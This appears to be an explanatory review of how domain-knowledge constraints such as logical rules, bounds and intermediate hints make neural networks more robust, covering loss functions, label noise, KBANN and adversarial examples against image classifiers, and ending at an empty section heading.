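# Using Domain Knowledge Constraints to Make Neural Networks More Robust

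## What domain constraints are and where they enter a neural network

Most neural networks learn a task from examples alone. An engineer who wants a network to recognise road signs collects photographs, labels each with the name of the sign in it, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't include the fact that stop signs are octagonal, which any driver knows. A domain constraint is a fact like this about the subject area, written so that a program can check a model's inputs or outputs against it. Researchers have built such constraints into neural networks since about 1990. At first they mainly wanted more accurate networks from fewer examples. Some later work also aims at robustness, meaning that the network keeps giving correct answers when something goes wrong with its inputs or training data.

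Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2022), in *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge*, found no accepted definition of domain knowledge beyond information about the problem. The wider field takes its name from *Informed Machine Learning* by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), which counts equations, logic rules and simulation results among the forms this knowledge takes.

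### A road-sign classifier

A classifier takes an input, here a photograph, and returns one of a fixed list of labels. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. Suppose that for one photograph the logits are 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 0 for "yield". The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

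p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

This gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The three probabilities must sum to 1, which suits labels that exclude each other. For properties that can be true at the same time, the network applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each logit separately. For example, another output could give the probability that the sign is octagonal, and a logit of −2 would mean a probability of 0.12.

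Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.14 if the photograph shows a stop sign and 2.14 if it shows a speed limit sign. Gradient descent then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η · ∂loss/∂w, where η sets the size of the step and ∂loss/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w. Backpropagation is the standard method for computing these derivatives layer by layer.

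For the invented photograph, the network gives 0.867 to "stop" and 0.12 to "octagonal". Stop signs are octagonal, so at least one of those numbers is badly off. A constraint can therefore expose an error even when the true label is unknown.

### What counts as a constraint

*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) defines the learning problem as a triple: the input features and outputs with their possible values, a finite set of labelled examples, and a set of logical formulas that specify which outputs make sense for a given input. For road signs, one such formula is ∀x. (Stop(x) → Octagon(x)), which means that for every input x, if the output "stop" is true, so is "octagon". Constraints can also take forms that look less like logic.

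| Kind | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rule between labels | A stop sign is octagonal | stop → octagon |
| Class hierarchy | Every cat is an animal | cat → animal |
| Numerical bound | No posted limit in the country lies outside 5 to 130 km/h | 5 ≤ prediction ≤ 130 |
| Monotonic relation | Predicted braking distance d never falls as speed v rises, all else equal | v₁ ≤ v₂ ⇒ d(v₁) ≤ d(v₂) |
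| Physical equation | Speed and friction μ fix the distance in which a sliding car stops on a level road | d = v² / (2μg) |
| Relation between input features | The mean speed of a trip cannot exceed its top speed | mean ≤ top |

The first two rows share a logical form, which Giunchiglia and colleagues call a basic rule. Basic rules can also exclude a label. For example, a shark is a fish but not a trout. The last row differs from the others because it restricts the model's input, regardless of its output. This restriction matters most when an attacker edits a data record, since no real trip could produce a record with a mean speed above its top speed.

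The direction of a rule matters too. "Stop implies octagon" allows octagonal signs that are not stop signs. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021), the source of the road-sign example, therefore treats the rule and its converse as separate pieces of knowledge with separate weights.

By definition, a constraint exposes only errors that break it, and it must be true where the system operates. A network that reads a 30 sign as an 80 still gets the shape right and stays within the bound. Japan's stop sign is an inverted triangle, so the octagon rule would count correct answers there as violations.

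### Four places where a constraint can act

Dash and colleagues sort techniques by whether domain knowledge changes the input data, the loss or the model. Changes to the input, such as an extra feature that records whether a molecule contains three fused benzene rings, give a network more information but do not constrain its output. Their scheme also covers only training, while some robustness methods check outputs after training. For robustness, it is more useful to distinguish four places where constraints can enter.

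The training loss is the most common. The engineer adds a penalty for breaking the rule:

total loss = task loss + λ · penalty

where λ sets how much the rule counts against the labels. A simple penalty for the octagon rule is the amount by which p(stop) exceeds p(octagon), about 0.75 in the photograph above. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, give a more general version with separately weighted terms for constraints on the inputs, on the outputs and on the function that the network learns. A penalty on outputs needs no label, so unlabelled photographs can contribute to it.

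A designer can build a constraint into the architecture so that no setting of the weights can break it. To enforce the rule that every cat is an animal, for example, a final layer might replace the "animal" score with the larger of the "animal" and "cat" scores. The network then never rates a photograph as more likely to show a cat than an animal.

A constraint can also govern how a system combines several predictions. Gürel and colleagues leave the sign classifier unchanged, train separate detectors for shapes and contents, and compute the most probable answer given all the outputs and the rules that connect them. This answer can differ from the classifier's, even when the classifier confidently predicts "stop", if the other detectors' outputs conflict with that prediction.

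The last place a constraint can enter is a check on the finished prediction. A small program tests the prediction against the rule and, if the prediction violates it, withholds the answer or passes the case to a person. The check does not correct errors, nor does it show which prediction is false when "stop" and "not octagonal" conflict.

A soft constraint penalizes violations during training but doesn't rule them out afterwards. A hard constraint is built into the architecture, which makes violations impossible. Dash and colleagues point out that penalties may not suit safety-critical uses, where engineers want the constraint to hold every time, and describe output layers that guarantee it. These layers guarantee only that the outputs are consistent with each other, so the outputs can still be wrong. For example, a network shown a rectangular speed-limit sign can satisfy "stop implies octagon"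 by reporting a stop sign and an octagon.

### Kinds of robustness

Giunchiglia and colleagues classify the methods in their survey by three aims: guaranteeing compliance with the rules, learning from less data, and beating the best existing results on benchmarks. Better robustness is not among them, and evidence that a rule helps with one of these aims does not show that it makes a network robust. The word "robust" also covers at least five properties that papers often merge.

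Three kinds of robustness concern the inputs a trained model receives. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the model err. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) describes an early case in which a little artificial noise led an image classifier to label a truck an ostrich with high probability, although a person saw no change in the picture. Natural corruption, such as fog, motion blur or a dirty lens, is not deliberate. Unfamiliar inputs, such as a foreign sign or an advertising board, fall outside what the training data covered. The model may be right to give these inputs no label, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well it handles them.

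The remaining two concern the training data. Label noise means wrong labels, typically from tired annotators or automatic labelling. Tampered training data contains deliberate errors. An attacker might paste a small yellow square onto some stop signs and label them "speed limit", so that the trained network gives that answer whenever the square appears and behaves normally otherwise.

Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. Gürel and colleagues note that even among attacks on inputs, a model trained to withstand one type typically does not withstand the rest. They therefore report results separately for physical attacks such as stickers on a sign, small bounded changes to pixels, types of attack that the defence was not designed for, and natural corruptions.

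Most of the measurements use adversarial examples. An attacker without limits could replace the photograph with a different one, so researchers set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they allow under a given measure of distance. Under the L∞ distance, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε, which permits a large change to a few pixels.

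Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst input within the budget. It reverses the logic of training: the weights stay fixed, and the attack changes the pixels so as to raise the loss. For the L∞ distance, each step is

x ← Π[ x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) ]

where ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted one whenever a step has overshot the budget. Adversarial training runs such a search during training and updates the weights on the altered images in place of, or alongside, the originals. Mumuni and Mumuni list its costs: it needs large numbers of adversarial examples, it can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

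Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs altered by a stated attack or corruption. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof exists that the model classifies them correctly under every alteration within the budget. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 signs correctly. It still classifies 60 of them correctly after a PGD attack, and 40 have a proof. The attack can miss an alteration that would cause an error, and the proof method can fail on a sign that is safe, so the number of signs the model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration is between 40 and 60.

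The usefulness of a robust accuracy figure therefore depends on the attack used to measure it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, including any constraints on the model. If an octagon detector runs beside the classifier, an adaptive attacker looks for one alteration to a speed-limit sign that makes the classifier label it "stop" and the detector label its outline "octagon". A test that attacks only the classifier will overstate what the octagon rule contributes.

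### From KBANN to neuro-symbolic systems

The best-known early system is KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, applied it to splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of the genetic sequence. Towell and Shavlik (1994) gave the full account in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*.

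KBANN turns a set of approximately correct rules into a network that gives the same answers as the rules, and then refines it on examples. For the rule "A holds if B, C and D hold and E does not", the unit for A receives a link of weight ω from each positive condition and −ω from the negated one. Its threshold is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of positive conditions. Towell and Shavlik commonly set ω to 4, which puts the threshold at 10. When all the conditions are met, the unit receives 12, which exceeds the threshold by 2, and the sigmoid returns 0.88. If any one condition fails, the unit receives 8 and the sigmoid returns 0.12. KBANN then adds links of near-zero weight to inputs that don't appear in the rules, so that the network can learn from examples what the rules left out.

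The rules set the network's initial weights, which training may then overwrite, so they are neither a soft nor a hard constraint in the terms used above. Towell and Shavlik described an optional penalty for moving away from the initial weights, but did not use it in any of the experiments they reported.

One task for KBANN was to recognise promoters, short sequences that precede genes, from 53 positive and 53 negative examples. The rules, taken from the biological literature, identified none of the promoters when used alone as a classifier, but they were a valuable starting point for training. On small training sets, KBANN's test error was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's on both promoters and splice junctions. With the largest training sets, its error was still about four points lower on promoters but two points higher on splice junctions, possibly because the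 sparse splice-junction rules held the network close to an inferior solution. Networks with the same wiring but random initial weights generalised worse than KBANN on the promoter task, so the benefit did not come from the wiring alone.

Training was also difficult because a network built from rules starts out with outputs near 0 or 1, whether they are right or wrong, and standard backpropagation with a squared-error loss barely corrects the wrong ones. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy, which improved both training time and accuracy on new examples.

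KBANN accepted only rules without variables or cycles. Later systems relaxed both restrictions. According to Giunchiglia and colleagues, early work dealt with rules that infer a class from input features, probably because many such rules were available from hand-built classifiers, while more recent work mostly constrains the outputs. By the time *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* appeared in 2017, the common method was to translate logical formulas into arithmetic that gradient descent can use, replacing the logical "and" with a t-norm, a function that extends "and" to truth values between 0 and 1. DeepProbLog, from 2018, instead passes a network's outputs as probabilities to a logic program and sends the gradient back through the program into the network.

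Researchers now call such hybrids neuro-symbolic AI. The term also covers systems that pair a language model with a theorem prover, where the formal rules mainly check the network's output.

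## Vanishing gradients and mislabelled examples in training on data alone

The outputs of Towell and Shavlik's KBANN began near 0 or 1 and barely moved, which is one case of a vanishing gradient. A weight whose gradient is close to zero barely changes, even when the network's answers are wrong. Gradients can vanish because the network has many layers or because its output has saturated, meaning that it is on the flat part of the sigmoid. Engineers deal with depth mainly through the architecture, which requires no knowledge of the subject area. The loss function determines how much saturation matters and how much damage a wrong label does.

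### Gradients that shrink with depth

The simplest deep network is a chain with one sigmoid unit per layer. With weight w(l) and offset b(l), layer l computes:

z(l) = w(l) · a(l−1) + b(l), a(l) = σ(z(l))

By the chain rule, a small change in a(l−1) changes a(l) by w(l) · σ′(z(l)) times as much. Backpropagation multiplies these factors together on its way from the output to the input. For ten layers:

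∂loss/∂a(0) = ∂loss/∂a(10) · w(10)σ′(z(10)) · … · w(1)σ′(z(1))

The derivative of the sigmoid is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0. If all the weights are 1, ten layers multiply the gradient by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The layers near the output then learn at a normal pace while those near the input hardly change.

Larger weights can raise the factor, up to 1 for a weight of 4, but they also tend to push z away from 0, toward flatter parts of the curve. A KBANN unit with weights of 4 and an input 2 above or below its threshold has a derivative of 0.105 and so a factor of 0.42. Ten such layers would scale the gradient by about 0.0002. If the factors exceed 1, the product grows with depth and training becomes unstable. In layers with many units, the factors are matrices, but repeated multiplication has the same effect.

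Sepp Hochreiter identified the vanishing gradient problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, and several changes to network design have since made it manageable. Rectifiers replace the sigmoid with max(0, z), whose derivative is 1 for positive inputs. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes a + f(a). Its derivative is 1 + f′(a), so the gradient still passes through where f′(a) is tiny. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a unit's inputs over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps most inputs out of the sigmoid's flat regions and enlarges gradients where the signals have become small.

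These remedies work equally well for road signs and genes. Penalizing outputs that break a rule is a poor substitute, because the penalty's gradient passes back through the same layers and shrinks by the same product. Some penalties also have flat regions.

### Intermediate targets

Knowledge about an intermediate layer is more useful here, because training can apply it directly at that layer. *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2013) tests this with an artificial task. Each image has 64 × 64 black or white pixels and contains three shapes, randomly rotated and scaled. Each shape is one of ten types, and the network has to decide whether all three are the same type. Guessing gives an error of 50%.

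Their network has two parts. A small network processes each of 64 blocks of the image separately and returns 11 numbers per block, enough to indicate one of the ten shapes or an empty block. A second network takes all 704 numbers and gives the yes-or-no answer. In one version, the researchers first trained the small network on hints, their name for the correct content of every block, then trained the second network on the final answer. In the other, they kept the same connections but trained both networks together on the final answer alone.

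In 2013 they reported that the version with hints learned the task perfectly and that every other algorithm they tried did no better than chance. The later journal article, *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016), shows a more gradual difference in test error:

| Network | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
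| Two-part network without hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Ordinary fully connected network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

A larger two-part network without hints reached 6.7% on 80,000 images after an extensive search for good training settings.

These figures alone don't show that training got stuck, because the two-part network without hints made no errors on its training images at any of the three sizes. It had fitted the answers without finding the pattern behind them. Two further experiments are better evidence of an obstacle in the search for good weights. In one, Gülçehre and Bengio generated new images continuously, so that memorising earlier ones could not help. After about a million images, the network without hints still had a test error of 27.5%. In the other, they gave the network hints for a single pass over 40,000 images, then removed them. By the 18th pass without hints, it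 made no errors on the training or test images, so ordinary training could evidently reach a perfect solution from a better starting point.

The researchers suggest that the difficulty comes from combining two strongly non-linear tasks. The second network has nothing useful to compare until the small network can tell shapes apart, but the small network gets little guidance from errors in the final answer until the second network compares shapes correctly. Hints break this deadlock, but they also provide 64 labels per image, while the final answer provides only one. The experiment therefore supports teaching a network the right concepts, but it does not show whether a rule without those extra labels would have done as well.

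Later work also showed that the hints were not necessary. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) trained a small, fully connected network on the same task without hints and reached 1% error with 80,000 images. They used only general techniques, namely batch normalisation, a smoother kind of rectifier, the Adam optimiser and a standard scheme for setting the initial weights. With about 486,000 images they solved the task completely. They then devised a harder task, in which the network must decide whether all the symbols in an image can be paired with a symbol of the same type. On the version with eight symbols of four types, ResNet-34, a standard image classifier with residual connections, averaged 79% accuracy after 100 million examples. A network they designed to sum up the types of pattern present across the whole image reached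 100%, again without intermediate labels.

*Knowledge Matters* is still the most direct demonstration that prior knowledge can remove an obstacle to training. Whether a network needs such knowledge to overcome a given obstacle depends on how good general training methods are, and these have improved a great deal since 2013.

### Saturation at the output

A network with a single layer can also have a vanishing gradient if its output is confidently wrong. Suppose an octagon detector has one sigmoid output, the label is 1, and the network predicts p = 0.01, a logit of about −4.6. The gradient on the logit is the derivative of the loss with respect to p multiplied by the derivative of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), which is only 0.0099 here because this part of the curve is flat.

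Cross-entropy, −ln p, has a derivative of −1/p, or −100 here, which cancels the effect of the flat curve and leaves a gradient of −0.99. Half the squared error, ½(1 − p)², has a derivative of −0.99, so its gradient on the logit is about −0.0098. Absolute error, 1 − p, has a derivative of −1 and a gradient of −0.0099. The same calculation for other predictions gives:

| Loss when the label is 1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
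|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.99 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Half the squared error | −0.0098 | −0.125 | −0.0001 |
| Absolute error | −0.0099 | −0.25 | −0.0099 |

If gradient descent acted on the logit directly with a step size of 1, cross-entropy would bring the prediction from 0.01 to above 0.5 in six steps. Either of the other losses would need more than a hundred. This explains why Towell and Shavlik got better results after switching to cross-entropy. (Flat regions also affect attacks such as PGD, which follow gradients too and can miss errors that exist.)

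Now suppose that the detector was right, and an annotator labelled a round speed-limit sign as octagonal. The label is still 1 and the prediction is still 0.01, so the gradients are the same as before, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes the network's mistake from the annotator's. With cross-entropy, the wrong label produces the largest gradient in the table. Each correctly labelled round sign with the same prediction contributes only 0.01 in the other direction, so it takes 99 of them to balance the wrong label. With absolute error, one is enough. With squared error, the wrong label's gradient is small, so examples with predictions near 0.5 easily outweigh it, but the correctly labelled round signs contribute even less, and it still takes 99 of them to cancel it.

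If a loss has small gradients when the network confidently disagrees with a label, wrong labels affect training less, but the network also learns slowly from its real errors. With cross-entropy, the network corrects real errors quickly but learns wrong labels just as readily.

### Memorised labels

A network with enough weights can fit every wrong label in its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. With the training settings unchanged, a version of the Inception image classifier reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test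 accuracy was between 86% and 89%. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, training accuracy on random labels was 95.20%.

Standard measures against overfitting did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. AlexNet failed to fit them when the researchers penalised large weights, but Inception still reached about 90% training accuracy on randomly labelled ImageNet with such measures in use. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples, where each example consists of d numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this requires about 103,000 weights, and the Inception model they trained on it had 1.6 million.

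*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from these experiments that deep networks generalise well on natural data but are not limited to simple functions, even in practice. Any harm from fitting every training label therefore comes from what the labels contain rather than from the fitting itself.

Once the network has memorised a wrong label, training on the same data no longer corrects it. In the octagon example, training raises the prediction for the round sign from 0.01 to 0.99, and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks from −0.99 to −0.01. At a prediction of 0.999, the gradient is −0.001. The correctly labelled examples have equally small gradients by then, so further training changes little. Any correction has to come from outside the labels, such as from a rule that the memorised answer breaks.

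Networks usually learn simple patterns from correctly labelled data first and fit the wrong labels later, a finding that *ChronoSelect* (2025) credits to Devansh Arpit and colleagues. Many training methods for noisy data rely on this order and treat an example whose loss stays small as probably correctly labelled. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes an exception. On arithmetic tasks, with every update computed from the whole training set, networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones at the start of training. The paper attributes this to the fact that a wrong label can produce a larger training signal per example than a correct one, as it does in the octagon case. In such tasks, selecting examples by their early loss could keep the mislabelled ones.

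How much a memorised error affects predictions on other images depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained simple networks on images of handwritten digits with randomly corrupted labels. They measured how much information the predictions held about the wrong labels beyond what the true digit would reveal. This information increased on the training images as the network memorised them but stayed near zero on new images with newly drawn wrong labels, because the network had learned the random errors only for individual images. When they replaced every label with a wrong digit, test accuracy dropped to 0.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing, because the labels consistently excluded the true digit and the network learned to exclude it too. They limit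 their conclusions to one architecture, two small datasets and artificial errors.

### Wrong labels in standard datasets

Real labelling errors are common and mostly follow a pattern. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a model's predictions. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged only a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

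| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate over all ten datasets was at least 3.3%. The true rate could be higher because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm had not flagged. But these errors include some examples with no clear right answer. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, a majority of workers chose the algorithm's alternative label for 1,428. For most of the others, they saw objects matching both the original and alternative labels, saw neither, or could not agree.

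Northcutt and colleagues found mainly systematic mistakes, such as an annotator labelling a tiger as a cheetah. A network can learn such a mistake as if it were a feature of the subject and repeat it on new images. Larger models did this more than smaller ones, matching the original labels of mislabelled test examples more often and the corrected labels less often. This makes it harder to measure what domain knowledge adds, because if a rule steers a model away from a common labelling mistake, the model loses points on a test set that contains the same mistake.

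### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

The comparison of losses suggests a remedy that needs no domain knowledge, which is to train with absolute error. Aritra Ghosh and colleagues had given it a theoretical basis. Suppose that a fraction r of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other c − 1 classes, and write L(k) for the loss that an example would have with label k. The expected loss for an example whose true class is y is

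(1 − r) · L(y) + r/(c − 1) · Σₖ≠ᵧ L(k)

With absolute error, the losses for all c labels always add up to the same constant, C. The sum over the wrong labels is then C − L(y), and the expected loss becomes

(1 − rc/(c − 1)) · L(y) + rC/(c − 1)

The wrong labels only rescale the true loss and add a constant. With this loss, unlike with cross-entropy, the network that is best on the noisy data is therefore also best on clean data, as long as r is below (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes.

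The proof concerns the best possible network, which training may not find. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. With absolute error, the highest test accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data was 38.29%. Cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. They proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy:

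loss = (1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

This loss becomes cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and the absolute error at q = 1. The researchers mostly used q = 0.7. In the octagon example, this value gives a gradient of −0.039, and about four correctly labelled round signs balance the mislabelled one. In a truncated version, the loss is constant for any example whose label has a predicted probability below 0.5, so the example drops out of training. Even correct labels fall below this threshold at first, so the researchers trained on all the data for 40 or 80 passes before dropping any.

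They tested the losses on artificially corrupted labels. The corruption was either uniform or followed a pattern, such as cats labelled as dogs in CIFAR-10 or each class labelled as the next one in the list in CIFAR-100. With 40% corruption, the test accuracies were:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, patterned | CIFAR-100, patterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 48.2% | 80.1% | 42.7% |
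| Absolute error | 67.0% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 8.2% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.1% | 61.8% | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Truncated version | 87.6% | 62.6% | 82.3% | 47.7% |
| Cross-entropy corrected with true error rates | 85.1% | 54.7% | 88.1% | 70.8% |

The new losses helped most with uniform errors, which are the least realistic. With patterned errors on CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu think this is partly because the confused classes are similar, which can lead a network to put high confidence on a wrong label, so that it looks no different from a correct one.

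The method in the last row of the table uses outside knowledge about the annotators. If they label 40% of cats as dogs, the corrected loss treats a confident prediction of "cat" as a 40% chance of the label "dog". When that label appears, the loss is only −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and the label does little to change the network's prediction. With patterned errors, this correction beat every other method, by 23 percentage points on CIFAR-100. But the advantage depended on knowing the true error rates. When the researchers estimated them from the noisy data instead, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 34.4%, below that of uncorrected cross-entropy.

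## Confident errors on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on correct labels can still be wrong with high confidence. The softmax probability of the top label depends only on how far its logit is ahead of the others, not on how closely the input resembles the training data. A classifier with the three labels "stop", "speed limit" and "yield" divides a total probability of 1 among them for any picture. If a billboard produces logits of 4, 2 and 0, the classifier labels it a stop sign with probability 0.867, the same probability it would give a real stop sign with those logits.

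### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the problem gets worse with distance. ReLU is the usual name for the rectifier, which either passes its input on unchanged or returns zero. Once it is settled which rectifiers are on and which are off, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit for label k is a linear function of the input x:

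z(k) = v(k) · x + a(k)

All inputs with the same on-off pattern form a region with its own v and a. The number of regions is finite, and each is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Now multiply every number in x by a factor α and let α grow. The input moves along a straight line. It cannot leave a region and come back later, because convexity would place everything in between in that region too. After a finite number of crossings it therefore stays in one last region, where the lead of the top label k over another label j is

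α · (v(k) − v(j)) · x + a(k) − a(j)

This lead grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability approaches 1. If the constants are zero and the logits start at 4, 2 and 0, doubling the input gives 8, 4 and 0 and a confidence of 0.982. At five times the original input, the confidence is 0.99995. The proof fails only for rare inputs where two labels tie, or if two labels have identical weights v in the last region. Hein and colleagues consider the second case hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

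Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. To see whether the result matters in practice, the researchers scaled up random noise images until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident in its predictions. The median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images.

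They also tested the network on ordinary images from other datasets. The middle column below gives the share of these images that would pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The last column gives the same share for a second network, which they trained to spread its probability evenly over the labels when it received noise.

| Input | Mean confidence | Share accepted | Mean confidence after training on noise |
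|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 95% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 71.5% | 76.4% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 81.8% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 100% | 11.2% |

Confidence is somewhat lower on unfamiliar images, but the difference is far too small for a threshold to filter them out. The extra training, which used a PGD search to find the worst noise, did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. It worked well on noise and house numbers but did not help with the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data.

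Radial basis function (RBF) networks don't have this flaw. Each unit responds to the distance between the input and a stored point, and Hein and colleagues proved that far from the data, the network's confidence is spread almost evenly over the labels. But accurate RBF networks are hard to train. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried several deeper models of this general type, and all those that resisted attack had high error even on their training data.

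### Unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would label confidently, without starting from a photograph. Their evolutionary algorithm altered images at random and kept the versions that raised the network's confidence in some class. For every digit, the algorithm took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that a network trained on handwritten digits classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like digits to a person.

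AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with images altered pixel by pixel. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. A second method built images from symmetric, repeating patterns and reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contained a fragment of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Some repeated the fragment many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn local details more than an object's overall structure.

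Their main explanation is that a classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image, not the probability of the image occurring. It divides all possible images among its labels, and most of the images it would label "baseball" contain no baseballs.

The researchers then retrained the networks with the fooling images as an additional class. On digits, the algorithm still found new images that fooled the network even after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, the median confidence on fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made by the same pattern method into the new class, so it had learned to detect the method's style rather than unfamiliar images in general.

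### Small changes that add up

Adversarial examples show that an input can be very close to the training data and still produce a confident error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label l to an image x:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with all pixels of x + r between 0 and 1

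Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the L2 distance. The paper reports such a change for every image tested. The truck that a network labelled an ostrich is one of its examples. For AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times larger made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The adversarial digits also fooled other, separately trained networks at rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

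Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of input space that random sampling would seldom hit. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that most networks are largely linear. Suppose an octagon detector has a single layer, which multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. For a round sign, the logit is −2, which gives a probability of 0.12. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change adds only 0.0005 to the logit, but together they add 5, so the logit becomes 3 and the probability 0.95. If each pixel were instead raised or lowered at random, the changes would mostly cancel, typically shifting the logit by about 0.05 and leaving the probability near 0.12.

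An attacker who can change each of n inputs by up to ε can shift the logit by up to ε · m · n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Because the limit ε applies to each pixel separately, a larger image lets the attacker shift the logit further without making the change more visible.

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels takes the place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

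x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The fast gradient sign method amounts to one large step of projected gradient descent (PGD). Its best-known example is a photograph of a panda that the GoogLeNet classifier labelled a gibbon after a change of ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A network with no hidden layers reached 99.9% error. This result fits well with the view that adversarial examples arise from linear behaviour in the models, and is hard to explain by the complexity of deep networks.

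### Predictive patterns that people do not see

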